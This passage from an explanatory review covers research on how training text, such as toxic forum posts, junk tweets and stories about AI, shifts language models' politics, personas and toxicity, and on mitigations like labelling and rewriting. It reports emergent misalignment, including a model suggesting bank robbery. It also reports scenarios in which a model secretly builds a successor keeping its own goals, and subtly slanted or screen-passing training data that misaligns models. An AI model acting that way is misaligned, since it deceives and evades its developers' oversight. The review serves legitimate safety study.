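The left-trained versions were better at detecting hate against minorities, and the right-trained ones were better at detecting hate against white people. The gaps are mostly one or two points, and the pattern doesn't hold for men, where training on right-leaning news gave the best score and training on right-leaning Reddit the worst. In a second task, detecting misinformation, both left- and right-trained versions were stricter with falsehoods from outlets of the opposite leaning and more lenient with those from outlets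 that shared their own.

Combining the differently trained versions gave better results than any single version. On one of the hate speech datasets, the combination was 90.2% accurate, compared with 88.8% for the best single version. This is some support for keeping a range of viewpoints in the training text. But combining models often improves accuracy anyway, and the combination was compared only with single models, so the gain may not come from the versions' political differences.

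### Do models match the politics of their training text?

Because pretraining is expensive, later researchers have compared existing models with the open corpora used to train them. In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025) made this comparison using 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion and voting rights. They searched five corpora for documents about each case and had a language model rate how strongly each document supported the ruling. They then compared these ratings with how often eight models supported the same rulings. The answers of two OLMo assistants correlated with the ratings for Dolma, their pretraining corpus, at 0.57 and 0.63, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Most of the models showed no significant match with the opinions of surveyed Americans.

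Ceron and colleagues found a closer match using eight broad policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. If S documents in a corpus support a policy and O oppose it, the corpus's stance is

(S − O) / (S + O).

For example, if 60 documents are in favour and 40 are against, the stance is 0.2. Across seven pairs of a model and a dataset used to train it, the correlation between the model's stances and the data's averaged 0.88. The weakest correlation, 0.66 for a model trained on the Pile, was not statistically significant.

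These correlations are weak evidence that any particular text caused a model's views. The political content of the pretraining corpora is very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model should match a corpus it never trained on almost as well as its own. In the Supreme Court study, six of the eight models matched Dolma and two other corpora, although only the OLMo assistants were known to have trained on Dolma. Both studies also used language models to classify the documents. If those models share the leanings of the tested models, the match will look closer than it is, though human checks of the labels make a large error less likely.

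Web text and models do seem to lean the same way politically. Finding out whether changing the text would change a model's views requires an experiment that trains a model on altered text.

### Two hundred questions about economics

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026), presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, reports a broad effect from fine-tuning on a very small amount of text. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers to 200 economics questions. They trained one version on right-leaning answers that favoured free markets and low spending, and another on left-leaning answers to the same questions. The answers were dry, academic and factually defensible, and they passed OpenAI's moderation.

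The right-trained version moved right on most of the other subjects tested, including criminal justice, medicine and moral reasoning, and the left-trained version moved left. Even answers about holidays and food shifted. Answers to questions with no plausible political side, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, hardly changed. The pattern also appeared when the models chose between two fixed options, so it didn't depend on the language model that scored the open-ended answers.

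When asked open questions, such as what it thought about a particular group of people, the right-trained version expressed extreme views 28% of the time, while the original model never did. Putting five of the training examples in the original model's prompt moved its answers in the same direction, but much less.

Some results don't fit a simple shift to the left or right. Graham and colleagues wrote 85 prompts to elicit hard-right views and 85 to elicit hard-left ones, and scored the answers for extremity from 0 to 1.

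| Model | Hard-right prompts | Hard-left prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4.1 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |

The right-trained version became more extreme on both sets by about the same amount. The fine-tuning may therefore have worked partly by weakening GPT-4.1's restraint in general. Some of the shift may also come from word association, since the right-trained version more often chose to turn right at a fork in the road.

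The effect was weaker in Google's open model Gemma 3, where the right-trained version shifted about a fifth as far as its GPT-4.1 counterpart and the left-trained version about half as far. When the researchers mixed the economics answers with an equal number of ordinary assistant answers, the left-trained GPT-4.1 kept about half of its shift, while the right-trained one still differed significantly from the original in only two of ten subject areas. A pretraining corpus dilutes any one source far more than that, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much a few slanted pages would affect a model during pretraining.

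### What a filter for slurs leaves in

Both experiments changed the models' politics using text that a toxicity filter would mostly keep. A model can therefore still learn a political position from polite text after a filter has removed abusive statements of it.

This also weakens the argument for keeping the boards so that a model can represent right-wing opinion. Developers don't need /pol/ for views that also appear in articles, speeches and civil discussions. The argument is stronger for beliefs that rarely appear outside such boards, though many developers would want to exclude those anyway.

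Filtering for slant requires judging sources and arguments as well as words. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers filtered their Russian-language data by topic to try to remove Russian state propaganda. They knew of no earlier language model whose developers had done the same. One reason they give for filtering is a network of pro-Russian sites that published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to get them into training data.

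### Are the boards too small a share to matter?

If a filter drops a board where one political side dominates, the remaining text should lean slightly the other way. The size of the shift depends on how much other text expresses the same views. Ceron and colleagues classified 2.17% of documents in Dolma 3, the pretraining corpus of Olmo 3, as right-leaning. If C4 has a similar share, then 4chan, which makes up less than one in 800,000 of C4's tokens, supplies less than one part in 17,000 of the right-leaning text in C4, even if every post on the site leans right. If filters had removed 99% of 4chan's text before the C4 count, restoring it all would still increase the right-leaning text by less than 0.6%.

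On these figures, removing the boards alone should not noticeably shift a model's political leaning. A toxicity filter for the whole web could have a larger effect, because it removes far more text and may remove more from the right than from the left. News sites and Reddit are also much larger sources of political text than 4chan, and in the 2023 experiment Reddit text shifted RoBERTa's social views more than news did.

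The best evidence that a small share of the training data can matter comes from a study of Chinese state media. Waight, Yang and colleagues searched CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus, for text that Chinese authorities had scripted or curated (*State media control influences large language models*, *Nature*, 2026). They found heavy overlap with such text in 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents, and in up to 24% of those that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would have missed most of them.

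Waight and colleagues then continued pretraining the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 on scripted Chinese news. After only 6,400 articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original's almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web text also raised the figure, but by less. The figure measures how often the new answer was more favourable, not by how much, so it can't be compared directly with shifts on the political compass.

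The researchers expect such influence to be strongest when a source produces a lot of text on a subject, repeats the same phrases, and writes in a language that is rare in the training data and used mostly in one country. Llama 2's training data contained relatively little Chinese. Posts on /pol/ repeat slogans, but they are mostly in English and about subjects that millions of other pages discuss. The boards could still noticeably affect a model's views on narrow topics where they supply much of the available text, such as a conspiracy theory that began there. A general political questionnaire would be unlikely to detect that effect.

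### How much of a shift survives post-training?

A shift in the base model matters less if post-training replaces it. Bhatia and colleagues tracked the stances of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through post-training and found that fine-tuning on example answers changed them quickly. In WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with an OpenAI model, 72% of the relevant examples took a neutral stance. Training a small Llama model on it raised the average probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a dataset in which most relevant examples were supportive, made it more supportive of immigration. Neither dataset was designed to teach political views.

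Preference training on standard datasets then changed the models' stances much less, though some methods raised support for action on climate change by up to 27 points. This is probably because the better and worse answers in these datasets usually differ in style and seldom in political stance. When the researchers made pairs of answers that took opposite sides, one method, DPO, shifted stances a great deal. Developers can therefore change a model's stated politics at this stage, but they usually don't try to.

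This suggests that two base models with somewhat different politics would give more similar answers after the same fine-tuning, but Bhatia and colleagues didn't vary the pretraining text, so it isn't proof. Ceron and colleagues found that Olmo 3 leaned the same way on policy issues before and after post-training. But the post-training data leaned that way too, with over six left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in the fine-tuning set, so post-training could have preserved the base model's views or replaced them with similar ones.

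The state media experiment is the clearest case of a shift that survived post-training, since Waight and colleagues gave every version of Llama 2 standard post-training before testing it. But that post-training was in English and the effect was strongest in Chinese, so the post-training may have had little effect on the model's Chinese answers. It might remove more of the influence of English forum text, which is in the same language and often covers the same subjects. As a first test, someone could give the same fine-tuning to the Harvard models pretrained with different shares of 4chan text, and compare their answers to political questions before and after.

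## Does it change the persona a model adopts?

Nobody appears to have pretrained models with and without forum text and then compared the characters they play as finished assistants. The closest experiments vary other training text, such as popular tweets and writing about AI systems. They suggest that a model learns to play hostile characters from many kinds of text, and that the last stages of training most influence which character an assistant plays.

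### One model, many characters

To predict the next post in a forum argument, a model has to represent what kind of person is writing, including their aims, temper and style. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) build a general theory of AI assistants on this observation in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems, and that post-training then refines one of these, the Assistant, which users mostly talk to. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter version for general readers, describes the Assistant before post-training as pure role-play.

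The theory predicts that training on an answer makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would have given it. Researchers had found, for instance, that a model fine-tuned to write code with security holes also began to express wishes to harm people. According to the theory, this happened because someone who secretly plants security holes is more likely than other programmers to be malicious. The same training examples no longer had this effect when the user's prompt openly asked for insecure code, since a helpful programmer would also do as asked. The theory would also explain why training on 200 right-leaning answers about economics moved GPT-4.1 to the right on unrelated subjects.

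Marks and colleagues also cite evidence from inside models. In one study, researchers found a direction in the activations that separates the Assistant from other characters. The base models already had this direction, and in them it seemed to represent helpful, professional people. Post-training had apparently selected a character type that the base models could already represent.

*The persona selection model* leaves open how complete its theory is. The model may be like a simulator with no aims of its own, in which case the Assistant's traits explain everything the system does, or it may have its own aims and play the Assistant only because that serves them. Evidence from inside the model may also overstate support for the theory, because the representations that survive from pretraining may be the ones researchers find easiest to interpret. A commenter on the LessWrong copy raises another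 doubt, citing a forecast that reinforcement learning will grow to use more computing power than pretraining and distort the original character. If that happens, the choice of pretraining text will matter less.

### What the theory predicts about abusive text

Marks and colleagues don't discuss toxic forums, but their theory implies that posts from a board like /pol/ add hostile characters to those a model can play, or give it more training in playing them. Whether the model plays one of these characters depends on the context.

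Some invented numbers show how much the context matters. Suppose that 1% of the speakers in the training text are abusive and the rest are civil. A conversation opens with a polite question to an assistant, and a civil speaker is 200 times as likely as an abusive one to be the person answering in such a conversation. The odds that an abusive speaker answers are

(1 / 99) × (1 / 200), or about 1 in 20,000.

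Doubling the share of abusive speakers raises this to about 1 in 10,000, which hardly anyone would notice. But if the conversation opens with an insult, and an abusive speaker is 20 times as likely as a civil one to answer, the probability of an abusive reply is 17% with the original text and 29% after doubling. On this account, forum text should change a base model's replies to hostile prompts much more than its replies to polite ones. Post-training should narrow the difference by making the Assistant's character less ambiguous.

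The speaker in a training example also matters. A /pol/ thread in a pretraining corpus is evidence about how /pol/ users talk. If a developer instead trains a chatbot to answer its users with the same insults, each example is evidence about the Assistant, and the theory predicts a much larger change in its character. Hobbyist chatbots built on 4chan data are therefore a poor guide to what the same posts would do in pretraining.

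Ordinary documents can still affect the Assistant if they describe it. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin replies in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although the training text contained no German replies. Stories about AI systems should therefore affect an assistant's character more directly than quarrels between people do.

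### Junk tweets and dark traits

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known experiment on low-grade social media text and personality, reported in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*. They continued pretraining four finished assistants, with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, on posts from Twitter/X. Each model trained for three passes on about 1.2 million tokens of either junk or contrasting posts, then on 5,000 examples of following instructions.

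They defined junk in two ways. The first used only length and engagement. Junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes, while control posts had more than 100 tokens and none of these responses. For the second, GPT-4o-mini sorted posts by content. Conspiracy theories, exaggerated claims, clickbait and showing off counted as junk, and thoughtful or informative posts served as the control. Human annotators agreed with 76% of its labels.

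Xing and colleagues measured personality with TRAIT, a set of multiple-choice questions that each describe a situation and offer four responses. Two of the four express the trait being tested, so a model that answers at random scores about 50 out of 100. Besides the usual five dimensions of personality, TRAIT covers three "dark" traits: psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people). The table gives scores for two of these under the first definition of junk.

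| Model | Psychopathy: original | Control | Junk | Narcissism: original | Control | Junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 | 33.5 | 21.9 | 47.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 9.8 | 14.2 | 13.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 9.5 | 4.4 | 12.2 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 30.0 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 21.5 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 27.4 | 12.0 | 19.9 |

The striking psychopathy score of 75.7 comes from only one model, Llama. In the other three, scores were between 1 and 8 points higher after training on junk than after training on the control posts, which were long tweets that nobody had liked. Even in Llama, about half of the rise also occurred with the control posts. Llama's score also didn't rise steadily with the amount of junk. It was 39.7 with no junk, 29.4 when half the text was junk, and 74.1 when four-fifths was junk.

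Machiavellianism rose in two models and fell slightly in the other two. Under the second definition, junk data raised Llama's psychopathy score from 25.8 to 46.1, but it also slightly lowered narcissism and Machiavellianism and made the model more agreeable.

Some of these changes may reflect general damage to the model. Llama's accuracy on a set of school science questions fell from 72.1% with the control posts to 57.2% with junk, mostly because it answered without working through the problem. A model that understands questions less well will tend to score closer to 50 on every trait, which could explain a narcissism score of 47 but not a psychopathy score of 75.7, so that model's answers did move toward callousness in particular. The decline in ability was largely prevented by cutting the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model, to a tenth of its usual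 value.

### What later tuning repaired

Xing and colleagues tried to undo the harm to Llama. They increased the instruction examples from 5,000 to 50,000, almost five times as many tokens as the junk. Separately, they continued pretraining on up to 2.4 million tokens of C4. The instruction examples helped more, but neither method restored the original model. After the best repair, the model still scored about 17 points below the original on the science questions, 9 points below it on finding information in long documents, and 17 points worse on a test of harmful requests.

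The repair figures cover those abilities and safety but not personality, so it is unclear whether the personality scores recovered. The repair was also milder than typical commercial post-training. It included no preference training, the stage that most reduces a model's tendency to act out harmful characters, according to work on Olmo 3 described below.

### How the tweets differ from toxic boards

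The junk tweets, which were short and popular, were barely abusive. A toxicity classifier that scores posts from 0 to 1 gave them an average of 0.052, compared with 0.031 for the control posts. About 37% of posts on /pol/ score above 0.5 on Perspective, another toxicity classifier, so their average must be at least 0.18. Scores from the two classifiers aren't directly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to show that this experiment was not mainly a test of toxicity.

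The first definition also depends on likes and retweets, which an imageboard doesn't have. A tweet with 500 responses comes from a lasting, named account and has pleased or provoked a large audience, whereas most posts on /pol/ get no direct reply. The two kinds of text are alike in being short. When Xing and colleagues tested length and popularity separately, short posts raised the risk score on harmful requests by 28.6 points and popular ones by only 6.4. They didn't test the two separately for personality. Boards full of short posts might therefore cause some of the same harm to safety even if their users were polite, though a thread keeps each post next to the ones it answers.

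Another reason not to apply these results to filtering is that the tweets came after all the original training. *Alignment Pretraining* shows how much the timing of training data can matter.

### Text about AI systems

In *Alignment Pretraining*, researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then midtrained them on 50 billion more. For one model, they used a list of terms to find documents about AI, including science fiction about hostile machines, and replaced them with other documents from the corpus. The flagged documents made up 9.3% of the pretraining text. The researchers trained two more models on unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well.

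The test has 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned choice. In one scenario, the model can build a successor that follows its developers' goals or one that secretly keeps the model's own goals. On scenarios that the synthetic documents covered, the model trained on unfiltered text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, the one trained on filtered text 31%, and the one with added examples of good behaviour 9%. On scenarios without matching documents, the rates were 40%, 22% and 6%, so memorizing particular cases doesn't explain the result.

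Guessing between two choices gives 50%, so the unfiltered model's 45% is not evidence of a settled bad character. That model also had the strongest tendency to choose answers by their position, which pulls the rate toward 50%. The 9% is more informative because a model can't reach it by guessing.

The researchers then gave all the models the same post-training. The next table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action in the scenarios with matching documents. In the last two columns, the prompt either gave the assistant no role or told it that it was helpful, honest and harmless.

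| Pretraining text | Base model | Assistant, no role | Assistant, "helpful, honest, and harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Misaligned AI, added throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| Misaligned AI, added in midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% | 42.3% |
| Misaligned AI, added at the very end | 73.5% | 45.7% | 42.6% |
| Aligned AI, added throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |

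Filtering gave the base model a 14-point advantage, which shrank to 4 to 6 points in these two columns. The advantage was still almost 10 points when the prompt told the model only that it was an AI assistant. Adding examples of good behaviour had a larger and more lasting effect than removing text about bad behaviour.

The model that trained on stories of misaligned AI throughout pretraining ended up better aligned than the unfiltered one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training, as the Harvard group argued about 4chan posts. But they have no firm explanation, and this model's misalignment rate had already dropped sharply early in midtraining, while it was still training on those stories. Each version was also trained only once, because repeat runs were too expensive.

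The same stories did harm when they came late. In the base models, 5.5 billion tokens of them spread through training raised the misalignment rate by 6 points, while 500 million tokens at the very end raised it by 29. The harm from the late stories survived post-training. If forum posts behave similarly, experiments that add them to a finished model greatly exaggerate the effect they would have when scattered through pretraining, and may even get its direction wrong.

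It is less clear how much text about one kind of character affects another. In a side experiment, the researchers added fiction with kind AI companions, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn*, and found that it reduced the misalignment rate much less than documents about high-stakes decisions did. If stories about friendly AIs transfer poorly to other situations involving AIs, quarrels between anonymous people may transfer even less.

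The researchers also gave the models TRAIT's personality questions. Among the base models, the added examples of good behaviour lowered scores for two dark traits, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but the Big Five traits hardly differed. Post-training removed most of the differences in dark traits. Psychopathy scores stayed somewhat higher in the unfiltered model and in one trained on stories of misaligned AI, but the researchers call these results inconclusive.

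### Do personality tests predict what a model does?

A person who scores high on agreeableness tends to behave agreeably. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same holds for 12 AI assistants. The assistants filled in standard questionnaires about personality and self-control, then did tasks adapted from psychology, including a card game that measures risk-taking, a test of social bias, and moral dilemmas, which the researchers repeated after adding a user's contrary opinion.

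Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the same direction as in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Large models did somewhat better, but only Qwen3 235B was clearly above chance, with 82% of links in the same direction as in people.

Han and colleagues also prompted the assistants to be agreeable. The assistants then gave much more agreeable questionnaire answers but gave in to the user's opinion hardly any more often, so a model's self-description is evidently much easier to change than its behavior.

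TRAIT is a better test than the questionnaires in that study, because the model has to decide what to do in a concrete situation rather than describe itself. Its makers also found that rewording the questions changed the results little. But the model still only picks from written options, and two results are reasons for caution.

In the tweet experiment, training on the control tweets lowered Qwen 3 4B's psychopathy score from 21.5 to 0.8 but raised its risk score on harmful requests from 23.2 to 39. Complying with harmful requests is different from being callous, but anyone who relied on the personality score alone would have concluded that the model had become safer.

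The other comes from *Alignment Pretraining*, where the filtered base model scored higher on the dark traits than the unfiltered one. This is probably because its training data contained too little text about AI systems for it to learn how an AI should answer, so its choices became more random. A bad score can therefore result from partly random answers, and a developer who wants to know whether forum text makes an assistant hostile should read its replies to users as well as its test answers.

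### When a model learns to represent bad characters

Researchers can also look for a character in a model's activations instead of its multiple-choice answers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues did this for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 points during the pretraining of the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model.

Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers had them continue sentences about a man called Alex. One description made him malicious and another made him kind, and the model had to write what he would do if, for example, he found a neighbour's lost wallet. A second model discarded continuations that were incoherent or didn't show the intended trait. The researchers then averaged the activations over the remaining continuations of each kind and subtracted:

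direction for evil = average for malicious Alex − average for kind Alex.

They then steered the model with each direction as it wrote about new situations, and measured how much more strongly the trait appeared.

The direction for evil worked almost as soon as the model could write coherently, and was close to full strength after about 12 billion tokens. The direction for humour had barely appeared by the end of pretraining. In a second model, Apertus-8B, the direction for sycophancy already worked at 210 billion tokens, the earliest version available, so it may have formed much sooner.

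If 4chan's share of Olmo 3's text were as small as its share of C4, the first 12 billion tokens would include fewer than 15,000 from 4chan's own pages, about as much as a long magazine article. The model must have formed the direction mostly from other text, which could include novels, news and arguments elsewhere on the web. The study didn't vary the training data, so it can't show which text mattered or whether a strict toxicity filter would make the direction form later.

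The earliest directions can steer the finished assistant, but they were more than 70 degrees away from their final versions. The directions for evil and impoliteness moved along parallel paths during pretraining, so the model's representations of malice and rudeness may be linked. If they are, abusive posts could affect both, but nobody has tested this.

Fine-tuning on example answers made it harder to steer the model toward impoliteness, probably because the examples are polite. Steering toward evil and sycophancy became less effective only after preference training. The directions used for steering were still present after every stage, which fits the theory that post-training selects from characters the model can already play.

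### OpenAI's "toxic persona"

Further training can bring such a character back, even if the new text contains no abuse. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers about a single subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. The model then gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects. After training on bad car advice, for example, it suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour beyond the training subject "emergent misalignment".

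To find the cause, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained theirs on GPT-4o's activations on some of its pretraining text, which gave 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

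The strongest of these is the "toxic persona" feature. Increasing it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character, and decreasing it suppressed the misalignment in the badly trained versions. Its activity also distinguished every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one.

Wang and colleagues then looked for the text that activates the feature most. In WebText, the collection of web pages used to train GPT-2, it was usually toxic speech by morally questionable characters, often in quotations. In records of real chats, the feature responded to prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards by giving it a persona. Six of the other nine features respond to sarcasm or similar text, such as mock advice and scathing reviews.

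Imageboards are full of insults and irony, so their posts would probably activate several of these features. But this would show only what the features respond to. Finding out which text produced a feature would require pretraining a model without that text. If quotes from villains are an important source, removing the boards would leave the feature largely intact, because novels, scripts and news reports also quote villains. A filter that removed all these quotes would also remove a lot of fiction.

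Removing the feature might not be desirable, since Wang and colleagues could use it to detect and suppress misalignment. When they mixed wrong answers into correct ones, the feature's activity rose clearly at just 5% wrong answers, but misaligned behaviour didn't appear until 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

The shift in character was also easy to reverse. Another 35 training steps on a small set of secure code examples almost eliminated the misaligned answers that insecure code had caused, and correct health advice worked nearly as well. This is more evidence that a small amount of text late in training can outweigh much more earlier text, whether the effect is good or bad.

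A toxicity filter offers little protection against this kind of change, because wrong advice about car maintenance contains no slurs or threats. In Anthropic's *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed that training data can pass even a safety screen and still misalign a model.

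## What can be done besides keeping or dropping the text?

A developer can label abusive text, rewrite it, exclude parts of it from what the model learns to write, or add comments to it. How much these methods matter depends partly on whether a model must be trained on filtered text to be capable. If it must, a developer has a strong reason to drop forum threads regardless of how they affect the model's manners.

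### Does a capable model need filtered text?

With enough computing power, filtering may not be necessary. Mohri and colleagues drew a random pool of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and used standard filters to make five smaller datasets from it. The strictest filter kept 2.1% of the text. They trained models on each dataset, often for many passes, and measured how well the models predicted text from three cleaner collections, including C4. Models across the study ranged from 15 million to 7 billion parameters.

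When trained on the raw pool, which was full of spam and page fragments, the smallest model never caught up with the same model trained on four of the five filtered datasets. But with enough training, models with 330 million parameters or more predicted clean text better when trained on the raw pool than on any of the five filtered datasets.

The researchers then added junk, such as web pages with their words in random order. A 330-million-parameter model trained on the pool plus several times as much scrambled text performed better than one trained on the pool alone. They argue that a large enough model can handle bad text separately from good text and still learn something useful from it. For example, a scrambled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" near "Paris".

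Raw text overtakes filtered text only with a large amount of computing. A one-billion-parameter model needed about one pass over a pool of 670 million tokens before raw text beat text filtered with RefinedWeb's rules, about three passes over a pool of 2 billion, and about ten over a pool of 10 billion. Extrapolating to a Common Crawl pool of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues project that raw text would overtake filtered text at around 10^30 arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current pretraining runs. That would be enough to train a model with roughly 170 trillion parameters for four passes over the pool. They cite a forecast of 10^29 operations by 2030, so filtering should remain useful for capability for some years.

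The study measures loss and benchmark scores, not how a model treats people, and none of its models had post-training. Most of the text the filters removed wasn't abusive, so the success of training on raw text is little evidence about forum posts. Mohri and colleagues checked whether Common Crawl contradicts textbook answers in subjects such as astronomy and genetics, and found at least ten supporting documents for every refuting one. This is weaker evidence about the popular misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests.

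### One post under each treatment

This invented reply from the baking thread contains an insult, informal spelling and correct advice: "ur yeast is dead, you moron. keep the packet in the fridge next time". The table shows what each method would do with it, assuming the method's classifier or word list catches the insult.

| Treatment | What the model trains on |
|---|---|
| Drop the page | Nothing from this post or the rest of the thread |
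| Drop the flagged sentence | keep the packet in the fridge next time |
| Label the passage | This is a toxic post. Post: ur yeast is dead, you moron. keep the packet in the fridge next time |
| Label each sentence | (marked "bad") ur yeast is dead, you moron. (marked "good") keep the packet in the fridge next time |
| Rewrite politely | Your yeast is dead. Keep the packet in the fridge next time. |
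| Rewrite with context | A beginner asked why a loaf hadn't risen. The reply correctly blamed old yeast, but it included an insult, which can discourage people from asking for help. |
| Hide the flagged word | ur yeast is dead, you (blank). keep the packet in the fridge next time |
| Mask the flagged word | The whole post, but without training the model to write "moron" |
| Add a reflection | The whole post, plus: "The advice is right. I would give it without the insult." |

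Nearly all of these methods need a classifier to find the abuse, and toxicity classifiers wrongly flag African American Language (AAL) more often than mainstream English. How each method treats harmless posts flagged by mistake therefore matters. Deletion is the harshest because the model never trains on them.

### Labelling toxic text

Developers can also label the toxic text. In the pretraining data, a program puts one marker before toxic text and another before clean text, so the model can learn from both and learn which kind to expect after each marker. When people use the model, the developer puts the clean marker before the prompt, and the model tends to continue in a clean style.

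In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared this method, which they call conditional training, with plain filtering. They pretrained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens from the Pile and used the classifier Detoxify to mark every sentence as good or bad. For the filtered version, they dropped the documents with the worst average scores and repeated the rest, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

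Conditional training lowered the average toxicity of the models' unprompted writing from 0.0141 to 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1. Filtering was also effective, but it reduced accuracy on a test of predicting a passage's last word, while the labelled model did slightly better than an ordinary one. Labelling from the start of pretraining worked better than labelling only for the last half or the last tenth. The labelled model also produced less toxic text in response to hostile prompts, though its toxicity was still rising after ten rounds of increasingly effective ones. Detoxify supplied both the labels and the final scores, which may make both methods look more effective than they are.

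In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023), Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at Nvidia tested two kinds of label on larger models. They split their corpus into passages of 2,000 tokens and scored each with Perspective. One method, MEDA, adds "toxicity: 0.5" before toxic passages and "toxicity: 0.1" before very clean ones. The other, INST, adds a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post." Both methods leave passages with middling scores unlabelled, along with some of the toxic and clean ones, so that the model also learns from ordinary text.

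INST reduced the toxicity probability (the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries) by 61% on average across four training set-ups with models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Replacing the toxic passages with clean ones reduced it by 17%. With 8.3 billion parameters, INST reduced it by 69.5% and replacement by 19.6%. Coarse labels worked better than exact scores. When MEDA used scores such as 0.67 instead of its two fixed values, the reduction in a small model fell from 36% to 7%.

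Most of the benefit depends on the label in the prompt. Without the label, INST's reduction in toxicity was 54 percentage points smaller. The model can still write insults, and anyone who can edit the whole prompt can use the toxic label to ask for them, as Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge.

INST improved average scores on four tests of detecting offensive text by 1.3%, but replacing toxic passages with clean ones improved them more, by 2.5%. Scores fell only when the researchers removed whole toxic documents without replacing them, which lowered scores by 8% in a single comparison of small models. A mild filter with replacement may therefore harm a model's ability to recognise abuse less than the studies of stricter filters suggest.

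*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* partly checks how large the benefit is. In its small models, MEDA and INST roughly halved the toxicity score on ToxiGen, from 41.4 to 22.0 and 19.0, respectively. They lowered the score on RealToxicityPrompts much less, from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1.

Labeling toxic text instead of removing it preserves all the dialect and knowledge it contains. A wrongly flagged post in AAL stays in the corpus, but the model learns to associate its style with the toxic label, so a prompt for non-toxic text might steer the model away from the dialect. None of these studies tested this. The main added work is running a classifier over the corpus, which takes little compute compared with pretraining.

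A web address can also serve as a label and needs no toxicity classifier. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes models pretrained with each page's source written before it. Starting a prompt with Wikipedia's address made these models' writing less toxic, and the effect was larger than in ordinary models. This could suit an imageboard, since a model could learn to associate the site's address with its tone. It would work less well for abuse scattered across ordinary sites, or for threads copied to other addresses.

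Neither of the two main labelling studies used text from a board like /pol/. The Nvidia corpus included technical questions and answers from Stack Exchange, but less than 1% of those passages were toxic. Its most toxic source was a collection of books.

### Rewriting harmful pages

Rewriting aims to keep a page's information while changing how it is presented. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini and colleagues scored pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). They used an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to rewrite pages scoring 1 to 3 in forms such as podcasts and classroom lectures, with explanations of why the subject is sensitive. These rewrites totaled over 100 billion tokens. They turned pages scoring 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then turned those conversations into articles about ethics.

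They added these materials one at a time and again tested each model's refusals after training on mathematics.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests complied with |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Safest pages only | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus articles about ethics | 20.0% |
| Plus warning tags and tag-avoiding generation | about 8% |

For the last step, the researchers inserted a warning tag at scattered points in unsafe passages during pretraining. As the model writes, a search procedure looks one token ahead and discards the half of the continuations most likely to lead to the tag. When the tags were added only during fine-tuning, the model still complied with about 30% of requests, which supports adding them during pretraining.

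The rewritten pages alone account for about ten points of the improvement over the safest-pages model. The later steps build on the earlier ones, so the table doesn't show what refusals or articles would achieve by themselves. The test also measures compliance rather than politeness.

Rewriting can lose facts. In one example that Maini and colleagues print, a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, is rewritten as a conversation between a parent and a child. The part they print explains that lynching was cruel and connected to racism, but leaves out the town and the year. Their models' benchmark scores held up, but such tests would rarely reveal the loss of such details.

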